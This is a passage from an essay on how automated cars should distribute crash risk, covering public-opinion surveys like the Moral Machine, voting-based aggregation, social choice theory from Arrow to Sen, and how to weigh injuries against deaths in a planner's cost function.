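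Lawlor does not say how small a negligible risk must be, and any threshold has awkward results. If the threshold were one in 100,000, a fleet that made a million swerves a year at that risk would kill about ten people a year in safe spaces, and the rule would permit every swerve. The rule would also forbid a swerve at twice that risk, even if it saved a busload of people.

A ban on swerving gives no guidance on an ordinary trip, because no position a car takes between a truck and a cyclist counts as doing nothing.

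Constraints can apply to a whole fleet instead of to single manoeuvres. The EU group's first recommendation works this way, since it compares the risk to each category of road user with what it would otherwise be. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of automated vehicles that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. These vehicles are better by total deaths, with 900 fewer, but the recommendation rules them out. Many tiny risks to cyclists would also show up in a fleet's record, even if each was negligible when the car imposed it.

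This form of constraint depends on how regulators define the groups. Pedestrians as a whole might be safer while those who walk on unlit rural roads are in more danger. With enough subdivisions, some group will almost always be worse off, if only by chance. For small groups, regulators would have to rely on injuries or near misses, because deaths are too rare. A limit on the fleet's yearly record also doesn't determine where one car should go when it has four pedestrians ahead and a cyclist beside it.

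## Letting public judgement set the weights

Each approach so far requires somebody to choose a number. A ban on swerving needs a threshold for negligible risk, the TUM planner needs weights for its terms, and adding up harm needs a weight for a serious injury. Experts disagree about all three. Geisslinger and colleagues would leave the final weights to a social consensus among road users. Several research teams have asked people what they want.

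Krügel and Uhl hold that citizens should have a say in which distributions of risk are acceptable, because they take part in traffic. An engineer can calculate how much danger a manoeuvre adds for a cyclist, but that gives him no special authority on whether she should have to bear it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls it a fallacy to assume that it does. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) add a practical reason in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the answer and refused to use the cars.

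These two reasons call for different evidence. If people have a right to decide, researchers should ask what they think is right. If the aim is to get safer cars onto the road, what people would buy or tolerate matters more.

### Approving of a car and buying it

In 2015, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked both kinds of question in six online surveys, with 1,928 participants in the United States. The finding that Bracanović quoted about the temptation to ride in protective cars comes from their article, which Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints with notes.

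In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, approval averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved. People still leaned towards the sacrifice when they imagined themselves in the car with a relative, though less strongly.

Participants were less willing to buy cars that sacrifice their passengers than to approve of them. In the third survey, they rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a relative to save more people. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points among different programs. The program that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for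 use in other people's cars, but 33 for buying.

A government could remove the temptation by requiring every car to minimise deaths, as Gogoll and Müller propose. Participants disliked that too. Average support for legal enforcement was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario of the fifth survey. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warn that the regulation could therefore lead to more deaths than it prevents. For example, if automated cars prevented 1,000 deaths a year and the harm-minimising setting prevented another 10, it would take 100 years for the setting to make up for a one-year delay caused by the regulation.

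The surveys don't show that a delay of that length would happen. In 2015 nobody could buy such a car, and participants answered just after picturing their own death in one. The researchers say the gap reflects opinion at the very beginning of a new issue and may not persist.

### Forty million choices

The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked them to choose between two outcomes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or swerving and killing three passengers. It collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. A session had 13 accidents, which varied nine factors:

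- the species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the potential victims
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often people spared characters with one attribute than characters with its opposite, averaging over everything else in the scene. People were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, but these effects were weaker.

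The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mostly of Latin America, France and French territories. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and strongly preferred to spare women and fit people. All three clusters had a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and a moderate preference for sparing people who were obeying the law.

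Respondents from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the greater number, and those from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally. Differences between individuals were small by comparison. Among the 492,921 people who completed a survey about themselves, none of the nine preferences reversed when respondents were divided by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion.

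Awad and colleagues don't conclude that governments should follow these results. They accept that policymakers may refuse to give children special status, as the German rules do, but warn of a strong backlash when a car first sacrifices a child.

The results are also less useful for setting weights than one might expect from so many responses. They record how often people spared a character, but setting the weights in a cost function requires knowing how much harm to one person people would accept to prevent harm to another. Every outcome was a certain death, so the choices don't show how many serious injuries people consider as bad as one death. In the six-person case, the results suggest that the car should avoid the four pedestrians, but the choice between the barrier and the cyclist depends on that missing number.

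### Offering equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine who thought that sex shouldn't matter still had to choose whether the car would kill a man or a woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can express that view. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to choose whom the car should save, and the other could also choose to treat both sides equally.

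The first group's answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, with 87.7% choosing to save women over men. In the second group, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally. A follow-up with 843 Americans reworded the third option, in case people had chosen it only because it didn't mention killing. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). Obedience to the law was the exception, since 53.1% would spare people who obeyed it over people who broke it.

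The Moral Machine's researchers replied that their site had also let visitors choose equal treatment. After judging the accident scenarios, visitors could choose to set a slider for each of the nine factors, and the midpoint meant the factor should not count. But the headline results came from the forced choices.

People's preferences are less clear when the groups differ in size. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair defend the use of public opinion in their 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, and call the preference for saving the larger group perhaps their most important finding. They cite Bigman and Gray as showing that 81.6% of people still preferred this when they could choose equal treatment instead, and that 17.9% chose equal treatment. In *Enter Technico*, a review of the book, Hölzer (2025) checked the study's supplementary data and thinks that Paulo and Kirchmair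 reversed the two figures.

Even if Hölzer is right, the answer is hard to interpret. Treating one person and five people "equally" could mean giving each side the same chance, as Taurek's coin does, or counting each life the same, which favours the five. In Bigman and Gray's third study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considers features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considers age, sex and status. This doesn't settle the matter, because participants could choose only between cars that counted people.

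### Risks instead of certain deaths

Krügel and Uhl also tested whether judgements change when death is only probable. They gave 1,011 Americans one dilemma each. In the standard trolley problem, 92% would divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% would, so losing certainty by itself made almost no difference. The share fell as the chance of escape rose to 20%, then 50%, and reached 49% when the chance was 80%.

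That last figure is what one might expect if people care about expected deaths. When five people each have a 0.2 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is one, the same as if the trolley is diverted, and participants split almost evenly. The pattern also appeared at everyday levels of risk, when a self-driving car had to pass close to either five road workers or one. The risk was always 1% for the single worker and between 0.2% and 1% for the group. At equal risk, 90% of participants would endanger the single worker, and that share fell steadily as the group's risk fell.

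These results weaken Nyholm and Smids's objection that judgements about outcomes that are certain are no evidence of how people judge risky ones. They don't show that each participant calculates expected deaths, because each saw only one dilemma, and the average can change steadily even if individuals have very different thresholds.

In Krügel and Uhl's German study, participants who imagined being the passenger still accepted extra risk for the benefit of others. Krügel and Uhl see this as another contrast with Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's American study, and think it could make a huge difference to whether people accept harm-minimising cars. But the German participants said where the car should drive, and the Americans also approved of sacrifice when asked what was moral. The Americans objected when asked what they would buy, a question Krügel and Uhl didn't put to their participants.

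In a newer study, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist, collecting their reasons as well as their verdicts. The car's passenger has to reach an important meeting on time, and overtaking would mean crossing a double yellow line. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. Such reasons help a designer apply a judgement to a new situation in a way that vote counts can't, although the views of 18 specialists can't be taken to represent the public's.

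### Predicting how people would vote

A survey covers only the cases it asks about, and a car will meet others. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data from 1.3 million people to build a program that predicts how they would vote on a new case. The approach, known as virtual democracy, has four steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
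2. Fit a model to each voter's choices. It describes an outcome by a list of features x, such as how many children or passengers survive, and gives voter i a weight for each feature. The voter's score for the outcome is βᵢ·x plus random noise, since people are not perfectly consistent.
3. Average the voters' weights into one set, β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N)/N.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the averaged model to predict what share of voters would rank the options in each possible order, and apply a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

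Voting rules can disagree, so the researchers looked for a property that would make the choice of rule unimportant. Option A swap-dominates option B if, for every ranking that places A above B, at least as many voters hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with A and B swapped. A voting rule is swap-dominance efficient if it never picks B when A swap-dominates B and B does not swap-dominate A.

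Suppose 100 voters rank the options in the six-person case as follows.

| Barrier above swerve | Voters | Same ranking with the two swapped | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, swerve, straight | 25 | Swerve, barrier, straight | 15 |
| Barrier, straight, swerve | 20 | Swerve, straight, barrier | 10 |
| Straight, barrier, swerve | 20 | Straight, swerve, barrier | 10 |

The barrier has at least as many voters in each row, so it swap-dominates swerving. It also swap-dominates going straight, so every rule with the property picks the barrier. Swap-dominance is a demanding relation, and *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) notes that it implies two weaker kinds of dominance, one based on majorities in pairwise contests and the other on how high voters rank each option.

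In the averaged model, an option with a higher average score, β̄·x, always swap-dominates one with a lower score. The program can therefore calculate this score for each option and choose the option with the highest, without simulating any votes. This is fast enough for a car.

Virtual democracy therefore ends in a weighted sum, like the cost functions in earlier sections, with the public supplying the weights. The averaging in step 3 can also overrule a majority. Suppose two-thirds of voters count a serious injury as 0.1 of a death and one-third count it as 0.6. In the six-person case, the choice changes from hitting the barrier to swerving when this weight rises above 0.175, so the first group would hit the barrier and the second would swerve. The average weight is about 0.27, so the car swerves, even though two-thirds of voters would choose the barrier.

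### Points for donated lungs

Public input has a smaller role in American lung allocation. Since March 2023, the national transplant network has ranked patients by a composite score of up to 100 points.

| What the score counts | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 |
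| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 |
| Difficulty of finding a match: blood type, height and immune sensitivity | 15 (5 each) |
| Efficiency: travel and distance | 10 (5 each) |

The network began with an exercise in which transplant professionals, patients and members of the public compared attributes two at a time. Suppose a participant judges urgency twice as important as survival after the operation, and survival three times as important as distance. The weights are then in the ratio 6:3:1, or 60%, 30% and 10%. Real answers are rarely fully consistent, so the method calculates the weights that fit them best. A committee used the results, along with simulations of who would get lungs, to choose the final weights.

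The ranking depends not only on the weights but also on a separate scale that converts each patient's condition into points. If almost everybody got between 20 and 24 points for survival after the operation, that factor would have little effect on the ranking despite its weight of 25. (Predicted survival after a transplant has little influence on the UK liver score for the same reason.) The scale for blood type caused a problem. Patients with type O blood can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can also go to patients with any other blood type. After the new score took effect, type O patients were getting transplants less often, and in September 2023 the network changed the scale to give them more points.

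The 20 points for patients under 18 openly favour the young, which the German rules forbid a car to do. One difference is that everyone on the list needs a lung and the network can publish its priorities in advance, whereas a car can protect a child in the road only by turning towards somebody else.

### Whose answers count

Visitors chose to play the Moral Machine, so they weren't a representative sample of their countries. Hölzer points out that no African cluster emerged because too few people there took part. Awad and colleagues reply that the answers correlate with independent measures of culture. For example, the more a country differs culturally from the United States, the more its answers differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). That is good evidence that the differences between countries are real, but it doesn't show that a country's average answer matches what its population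 thinks. A representative sample, like the one Krügel and Uhl used in Germany, addresses this problem better than more volunteers would.

Even a perfect sample might not give the decision to those who bear the risk. In a town with a million drivers and 100,000 cyclists, a vote on how close cars may pass to cyclists gives drivers ten times as many votes as cyclists. Henning's proposal to give more voting power to people with more at stake would help, but somebody must then decide how much more each cyclist has at stake.

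People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. Offering the option of equal treatment changed answers greatly, as did asking what people would buy instead of what is moral. In a study of 1,138 Americans by Krügel, Uhl and Bryn Balcombe, people's choice between two risky manoeuvres depended on whether the car would stop and call the police after a collision, even though any collision was fatal either way. Defenders of using public judgement can reply that some of these shifts are reasonable, since a car that flees the scene is worse in a way that a count of deaths misses. This reply works for the police call but not for the forced choices, where the question made people seem to hold a view that most of them reject.

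Some preferences are objectionable however researchers collect them. Noah Goodall told Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that people had suggested unethical actions such as putting dogs ahead of criminals. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between Black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want cars to discriminate by race.

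Paulo and Kirchmair reply that governments should combine public preferences with moral theory. They use collective reflective equilibrium in practice, a method developed by Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane. Researchers first "launder" the preferences by removing those that reflect bias or a badly designed question. The better a policy fits both the remaining preferences and the moral theories that philosophers take seriously, the more support it has. Hölzer welcomes the aim but objects that the method doesn't specify how to balance the two when they conflict. He would also exclude studies about things cars can't detect, since current systems can't reliably recognise age, sex or status and sometimes can't count the people ahead.

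### Voting on crashes or on how to build the car

Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, object that a verdict about a crash doesn't tell engineers how to train a car. Much of a car's software learns from examples, and adding examples of one situation affects how the car drives in others. Suppose training on crash dilemmas would save 40 lives a year in those dilemmas but make ordinary driving slightly worse, causing 60 more deaths a year. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible should leave the dilemmas out, even if the car then sometimes hits five people instead of one. Directly programming the public's verdict that five matter more than one would be a mistake in this case, even though the verdict is correct.

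This is a good objection to copying Moral Machine verdicts into a car. It is weaker against asking people about the principles behind the whole design, or about the constant shifts of risk in ordinary driving, which Shariff stressed to Inside Science. A planner with an explicit cost function needs weights for those shifts. The German study of where a car should drive comes closer to providing those weights than a choice between two deaths does.

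### Whether a vote replaces moral judgement

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, separate two tasks that are both called aggregation. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on a decision, such as harms, rights and fairness. Social aggregation combines different people's opinions about the decision. Designers who can't agree on how to combine the moral considerations often turn to combining opinions, hoping to avoid the moral dispute. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the dispute, because someone still has to decide whose opinions count, how to represent and weigh them, and which procedure to use.

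The choice of procedure alone can determine the result. Suppose 100 voters rank the options in the six-person case like this:

- 40 voters: straight, barrier, swerve
- 35 voters: swerve, barrier, straight
- 25 voters: barrier, swerve, straight

If the option with the most first choices wins, the car goes straight. If the top two options go to a run-off, hitting the barrier is eliminated and the car swerves, because swerving beats going straight by 60 to 40. If the winner must beat each rival in a separate vote, the car hits the barrier, because that option beats going straight by 60 to 40 and swerving by 65 to 35. All three procedures treat the voters equally.

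No option swap-dominates the others here, so the property that Noothigattu and colleagues use can't determine which one to choose. Their program avoids such cases by replacing the voters with a single averaged model, in which one option always dominates unless scores tie. Averaging the voters is also a choice about whose opinions count. Because the model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, a voter who answers consistently gets larger weights than one who wavers, and therefore more influence on the average.

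We can't use mathematics to find a neutral procedure either. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet certain reasonable conditions in every case. These include that the collective ranking follows any preference everybody shares, that the order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person dictates the result. Baum and Slavkovik add Amartya Sen's point that some matters should stay with the individual, whatever the majority prefers. For example, a cyclist might object to letting a vote decide whether cars may swerve into her.

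Baum and Slavkovik want the designers of social aggregation to state their assumptions, let others challenge them and revise them when necessary, but they don't reject aggregation itself. A defender of public judgement can accept this and add that people who disagree about whom a car should endanger may still agree on a fair way to decide, as citizens do when they accept an election they lost. That reply is plausible for a national vote on published rules, but weaker for an online game whose players never agreed to set a car's weights, or for a model whose averaging few of them would notice.

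A regulator could test how much the procedure matters by rerunning the calculation with different samples, question wordings and voting rules. If the car would do the same thing every time, the regulator could rely on the result with some confidence. If the car's action changed with the procedure, as with the 100 voters above, the regulator would have to defend the procedure on moral grounds.

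## Whether different people's harms fit on one scale

A ranking records that the cyclist would rather the car hit the barrier than swerve, but not how much she would lose if it swerved. A cost function has to put her loss, the passenger's and the pedestrians' on one scale, so whoever writes it makes an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's loss is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's. Economists spent much of the twentieth century arguing about whether such judgements have any basis in fact.

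### Robbins's doubt

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) raised his doubt while attacking a popular argument for redistribution. According to that argument, people value each extra pound less the more pounds they have, so a pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, and giving the rich man's pound to the poor man raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that each person values an extra pound less as he gets richer, but denied that this tells us how much a pound is worth to one person compared with another.

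If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A, or offer him both and watch which he takes. It is harder to resolve a disagreement about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. Asking them doesn't help if each claims to be the more satisfied, because neither can look into the other's mind. Testing their blood wouldn't help either, because that would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", as Robbins wrote.

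Robbins knew that people make these comparisons every day. Western democracies assume, for purposes such as taxation, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. He was willing to accept this as a convenient assumption but objected to presenting it as science, because no observation could refute a visitor who claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income. The case for counting people equally would have to come from convenience or moral obligation. In a comment first published in 1938, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), he called the practical implications of his dispute with Roy Harrod, a fellow economist, "very slender".

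A carmaker could make the visitor's claim about its own customers, and crash data couldn't refute it either. The German ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics rules out the claim even if no one can disprove it.

### What rankings cannot settle

Kenneth Arrow shared Robbins's doubt and saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's, so he asked what a group could do with rankings alone. He wanted a method that turns every possible combination of individual rankings into a collective ranking, which could contain ties but not cycles. He proved that no such method can also meet the three conditions listed in the previous section.

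Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. Suppose one voter ranks the options straight, barrier, swerve, another ranks them barrier, swerve, straight, and a third ranks them swerve, straight, barrier. Two of the three prefer going straight to the barrier, two prefer the barrier to swerving, and two prefer swerving to going straight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) repeats a remark that the theorem concerns "trying to do too much with too little information". The six-person case shows how little information rankings carry. If everyone cares only about their own safety, each person puts the option that endangers them in last place and ties the other two. Those rankings would be the same whether the barrier was certain to kill the passenger or could only bruise him, so a method that uses only rankings must make the same choice in both situations.

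### Sen's answer

Amartya Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), reports that Arrow's impossibility remains even if people can state how strongly they prefer one option to another, as long as each person uses a private scale. Comparisons between people do remove it, even if we can judge only who is worse off than whom and not by how much.

Let Wᵢ be a number for person i's well-being. A person's choices among gambles fix this number only up to a change of the form

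Wᵢ* = aᵢ·Wᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ above 0

just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two versions of one temperature scale. If nobody can compare people, the aᵢ and bᵢ may differ from person to person, and a rule makes sense only if no such change can alter its choice.

Adding people's losses fails this test. Counting deaths and serious injuries together, the six-person totals are 0.48 for going straight, 0.53 for the barrier and 0.20 for swerving, so swerving has the lowest total and wins. Multiplying the cyclist's scale by three raises the total for swerving to 0.60, so going straight wins, even though she still ranks every option and every gamble the same way. To add people's losses, one must know that a unit on her scale is as large as a unit on everyone else's. Adding a constant to her scale would not change the ranking, because it would change all three totals equally.

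Maximin, unlike the plain total, can change its choice when a constant is added to one person's scale. When each person's well-being is measured as 1 minus their chance of death or serious injury, the worst-off person has 0.88 if the car goes straight, 0.47 if it hits the barrier and 0.80 if it swerves, so maximin picks going straight. Adding 0.6 to the passenger's scale gives him 1.07 if the car hits the barrier. The worst-off people under that option are then the five others, with 1 each, so maximin picks the barrier. The plain total still picks swerving.

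The table applies this test to other rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the requirements for adding, maximin, priority for the worse-off and counting people below a line. The remaining rows follow from the same reasoning.

| Rule | What it must compare between people | Changes of scale that cannot alter the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Any method using only rankings | Nothing | Any that keep each person's own order |
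| Adding up harm | Sizes of gains and losses | The same multiplier for everyone, and any constant for each person |
| Maximin and leximin | Levels of well-being | Any order-preserving change, if it is the same for everyone |
| A mix of the total and the worst-off | Both sizes and levels | The same multiplier and the same constant for everyone |
| Square roots, to favour the worse-off | Both, measured from a shared zero | The same multiplier for everyone |
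| Counting people below a line | Which side of the line each person is on | Any order-preserving change that leaves the line in place |
| A lottery between certain deaths | Nothing, provided each death counts once | Any |

An advantage of Scharding's lottery is that someone who shares Robbins's doubt can still use it. But it avoids comparing losses only when every loss is a death. If one side faces death and the other a broken leg, a lottery that ignores the difference is hard to defend, and one that adjusts the odds has to compare the losses, like any other rule.

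A mix of the total and the worst-off needs more information than adding or maximin does alone, and it can let people whom no option affects change the choice. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that, if both levels and differences of well-being are comparable, a short list of conditions leaves only leximin and rules that add up well-being (apart from how they break ties). One of those conditions is that unaffected people can't influence the choice. Suppose a car scores each option by adding its total expected harm to the expected harm of its worst-off person, using the grade 3 weight of 0.105. The scores are 0.153 for going straight, 0.165 for the barrier and 0.221 for swerving, so the car goes straight. If we include a seventh person who faces an expected harm of 0.5 whatever the car does, he is the worst-off under every option. Only the totals then distinguish the options,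 and the car hits the barrier.

### Why engineers seem to escape the problem

The proxies in crash planners, such as the chance of injury, have units that are the same for everyone. A 0.20 chance of injury is the same probability whoever faces it, so it would make no sense to multiply the cyclist's chance by three just to change its units. Engineers can therefore add these proxies without deciding whose loss is larger.

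Some of these proxies also require less comparison between people's harms than they seem to. The encyclopedia's example of counting people below a line is a crude measure of poverty, which records how many people are poor but not how poor they are. MAIS3+ similarly records how many injuries reach a severity threshold but not how far past it they are. A planner that minimises the expected number of such injuries needs only one shared threshold and a decision to count each injury that reaches it once.

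Injury grades give everyone a shared ordered scale, which offers another way around Arrow's theorem. In one voting method, people grade every option and the group adopts the middle grade for each. This would be a poor rule for crashes, because five of the six people would be unhurt whether the car hit the barrier or swerved. Both options would get the same middle grade, even if one option were certain to kill someone. Using the worst grade, as maximin would, makes better use of the scale.

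But equal measurements do not show that two people's losses are equal. Losing a hand is a grade 3 injury for both a violinist and a retired judge, and a 0.10 chance of death is the same number for a man of 20 and a man of 90. Using the proxy means treating these losses as equal by convention. A predicted speed change measures only speed, so, like Robbins's blood test, it cannot show whether two people's losses are the same size.

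The QALY uses a similar convention by treating the distance between death and full health as equally large in every life. The encyclopedia describes a related method, which aligns people's scales by matching their most and least preferred outcomes, and gives a reason to doubt that it is fair. Under this method, a person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar would count as equally well off when each got what they wanted, although satisfying the second costs far more.

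Robbins's standard of proof also seems too high. Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that people could hardly understand one another's minds without comparing them with their own. A paramedic who treats a patient with a crushed chest before one with a sprained wrist is making an interpersonal comparison, and her inability to feel either patient's pain doesn't seem to make it arbitrary. Robbins's doubt is more convincing when the harms are close in size or different in kind.

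### Death compared with disability

The weight given to a serious injury represents how bad it is compared with other kinds of harm. The same weight has to apply to different people, who may disagree about which harm is worse, as well as by how much.

When researchers ask people to compare states of health for the QALY, some rate the most severe states as worse than being dead. Such a state gets a weight below zero. Suppose an injury would leave a pedestrian with a weight of −0.2 for the 40 years she has left. Compared with full health, she would lose 40 × 1.2 = 48 QALYs, whereas death would lose her 40, so the injury counts as 1.2 deaths. If she would certainly die without braking and certainly survive in that state with it, a planner minimising lost QALYs would not brake.

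Counting some injuries as worse than death would be a terrible rule for a car. The car has no way to determine whether a particular pedestrian would rather die than live with the injury, and if she survives she can still form her own view. Designers can avoid this rule by never giving an injury more weight than a death. The official fractions meet that limit if only a person's worst injury counts. The cap overrides what some people sincerely think about their own lives, so it is a public rule about harm, not just a report of their preferences.

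The weight can also depend on who is asked. People who live with a disability often rate their health higher than members of the public do when they imagine having it. Suppose the public gives life after a certain injury a weight of 0.7 and patients give it 0.9. With the same number of years left, the injury counts as 0.3 of a death on the public's ratings and 0.1 on the patients'. In the six-person case, the car would swerve towards the cyclist if it used the public's ratings, but hit the barrier if it used the patients'.

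There are reasons to doubt both groups' ratings. Members of the public may picture the first weeks after the accident and overlook how people adapt. Patients know what the condition is like, but Sen warns that people in lasting deprivation may learn to take pleasure in small achievements and limit their desires to what they can get. He argues that they are still deprived, even though their satisfaction is real. Patients may also have begun to use the scale differently, so that 0.9 no longer means what it did before the injury. This is Robbins's problem again, because it is hard to tell whether different ratings reflect differences in how people live or in how they use numbers.

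### Harms that are neither worse nor equal

Anyone who searches for the correct weight assumes that some number of injuries is exactly as bad as one death. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation she calls being "on a par".

The usual argument for this uses a small improvement. Suppose that someone, after careful thought, judges neither death nor a severe brain injury to be worse for her. If the two were equally bad, any improvement to the injury, however small, would make it the lesser harm. So if she learns that the injury would come with one fewer headache a year, and she still can't say that it is better or worse than death, the two weren't equally bad.

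Chang uses a chain of small steps to argue against the conclusion that the harms can't be compared at all. The chain starts with a sprained finger, which is certainly less bad than death, and the injury gets slightly worse at each step until it becomes the brain injury. Chang doubts that one tiny step could make the injury impossible to compare with death. Critics reply that the same pattern appears with vague words, since removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap, though no single grain makes the difference. On that view, it is indeterminate which harm is worse.

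Designers don't have to settle this dispute. If the harms are on a par, incomparable or vaguely ordered, no single weight is correct, so better surveys won't find one. In any of these cases, a range of weights would represent the facts more accurately than a precise figure.

### A public standard of harm

One option is for the harm score to measure something other than personal welfare. Sen points out that his methods work for any kind of advantage, including resources and opportunities, and that Rawls's primary goods already offer a standard that doesn't depend on how happy those goods make anyone. A public standard for crashes could score death, pain and the loss of abilities such as walking, seeing and working at the same rate for everybody.

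A public standard suits cars. Nobody gets more protection by having expensive tastes or by insisting that a scar would ruin her life, and the car doesn't have to estimate what a stranger values. Regulators can publish the standard, and people can challenge it.

This approach hides real differences between people. Sen himself thinks comparing resources is not enough, because people differ in what they can do with them. A broken leg limits a cycle courier more than a desk worker. Designers could allow for this when they set the average weights, but a car couldn't adjust for individuals without identifying them.

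Harsanyi's theorem concerns people's own utilities, so it doesn't directly support adding up scores from a public standard that overrides them. As Robbins expected, the case for counting everyone equally then has to come from a moral or political principle, such as equal status before the law.

### Ranges of weights

A standard for comparing harms may still leave doubt about how much one person's loss counts next to another's. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, addressed the cases between full comparability and none. His Nobel lecture gives the example of the burning of Rome. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even though we cannot match his feelings to theirs unit by unit.

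To apply the idea, allow each person's harm Hᵢ a weight aᵢ within some range. Option x is better than option y only if

Σᵢ aᵢ·Hᵢ(x) < Σᵢ aᵢ·Hᵢ(y)

for every allowed set of weights. If only equal weights are allowed, this is the plain total. If every positive weight is allowed, x is better only when it is worse for nobody and better for somebody.

The next table shows how uncertain the personal weights can be in the six-person case without changing which option wins. The chosen option always wins if the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is below the figure in the last column.

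| Weight of a serious injury | Choice with equal personal weights | Largest tolerable ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | Barrier | 1.34 |
| 0.266 | Swerve | 1.29 |
| 0.593 | Swerve | 1.99 |
| 1 | Swerve | 2.40 |

If a serious injury counts as much as a death, the comparison between people can be very rough without changing the choice. Swerving stays best as long as no person's loss counts 2.4 times as much as another's, so tripling the cyclist's scale reversed the choice, but doubling it would not have. With the lower injury weights, a difference of about a third between people is enough to change the choice.

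Designers can treat the injury weight in the same way. Suppose it can lie anywhere between 0.105 and 0.593, the official fractions for grades 3 and 5, and everyone counts equally. Swerving toward the cyclist is better than going straight throughout that range, so the car can rule out going straight. It can't choose between swerving and hitting the barrier, because swerving is better only if the weight is above 0.175.

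A planner that acts only when all plausible weights favor the same option could not choose here, yet the car will hit something. One possible tie-breaker is to pick the option whose largest possible mistake is smaller. If the true weight is 0.105, swerving is worse than the barrier by 0.028 of a death. If it is 0.593, the barrier is worse than swerving by 0.167, so the tie-breaker picks swerving. But this result depends on where the range ends. With an upper limit of 0.2, the barrier could be worse by only 0.01, and the same tie-breaker would pick the barrier. Whoever sets the range may therefore be choosing between swerving and the barrier, a choice the range was supposed to leave open.

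A program that replans many times a second can end up with a worse option if it treats unresolved choices as ties. It might start to swerve, switch to the barrier because neither option is better at every weight, and then switch back when the cyclist's chance of death has risen from 0.10 to 0.11. Swerving is now worse than it was at the start, though neither change looked like a mistake. The program can avoid this by keeping its current plan unless another option is better at every weight in the range.

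Checking whether every weight in a range leads to the same choice is most useful before a car goes on sale. Engineers can run thousands of simulated scenes with each weight and find those in which the choice never changes. For these scenes, nobody needs to settle how bad a crushed leg is compared with death. In the other scenes, the weight affects who gets hurt, and regulators could openly set a rule instead of relying on whichever number an engineer happened to enter.
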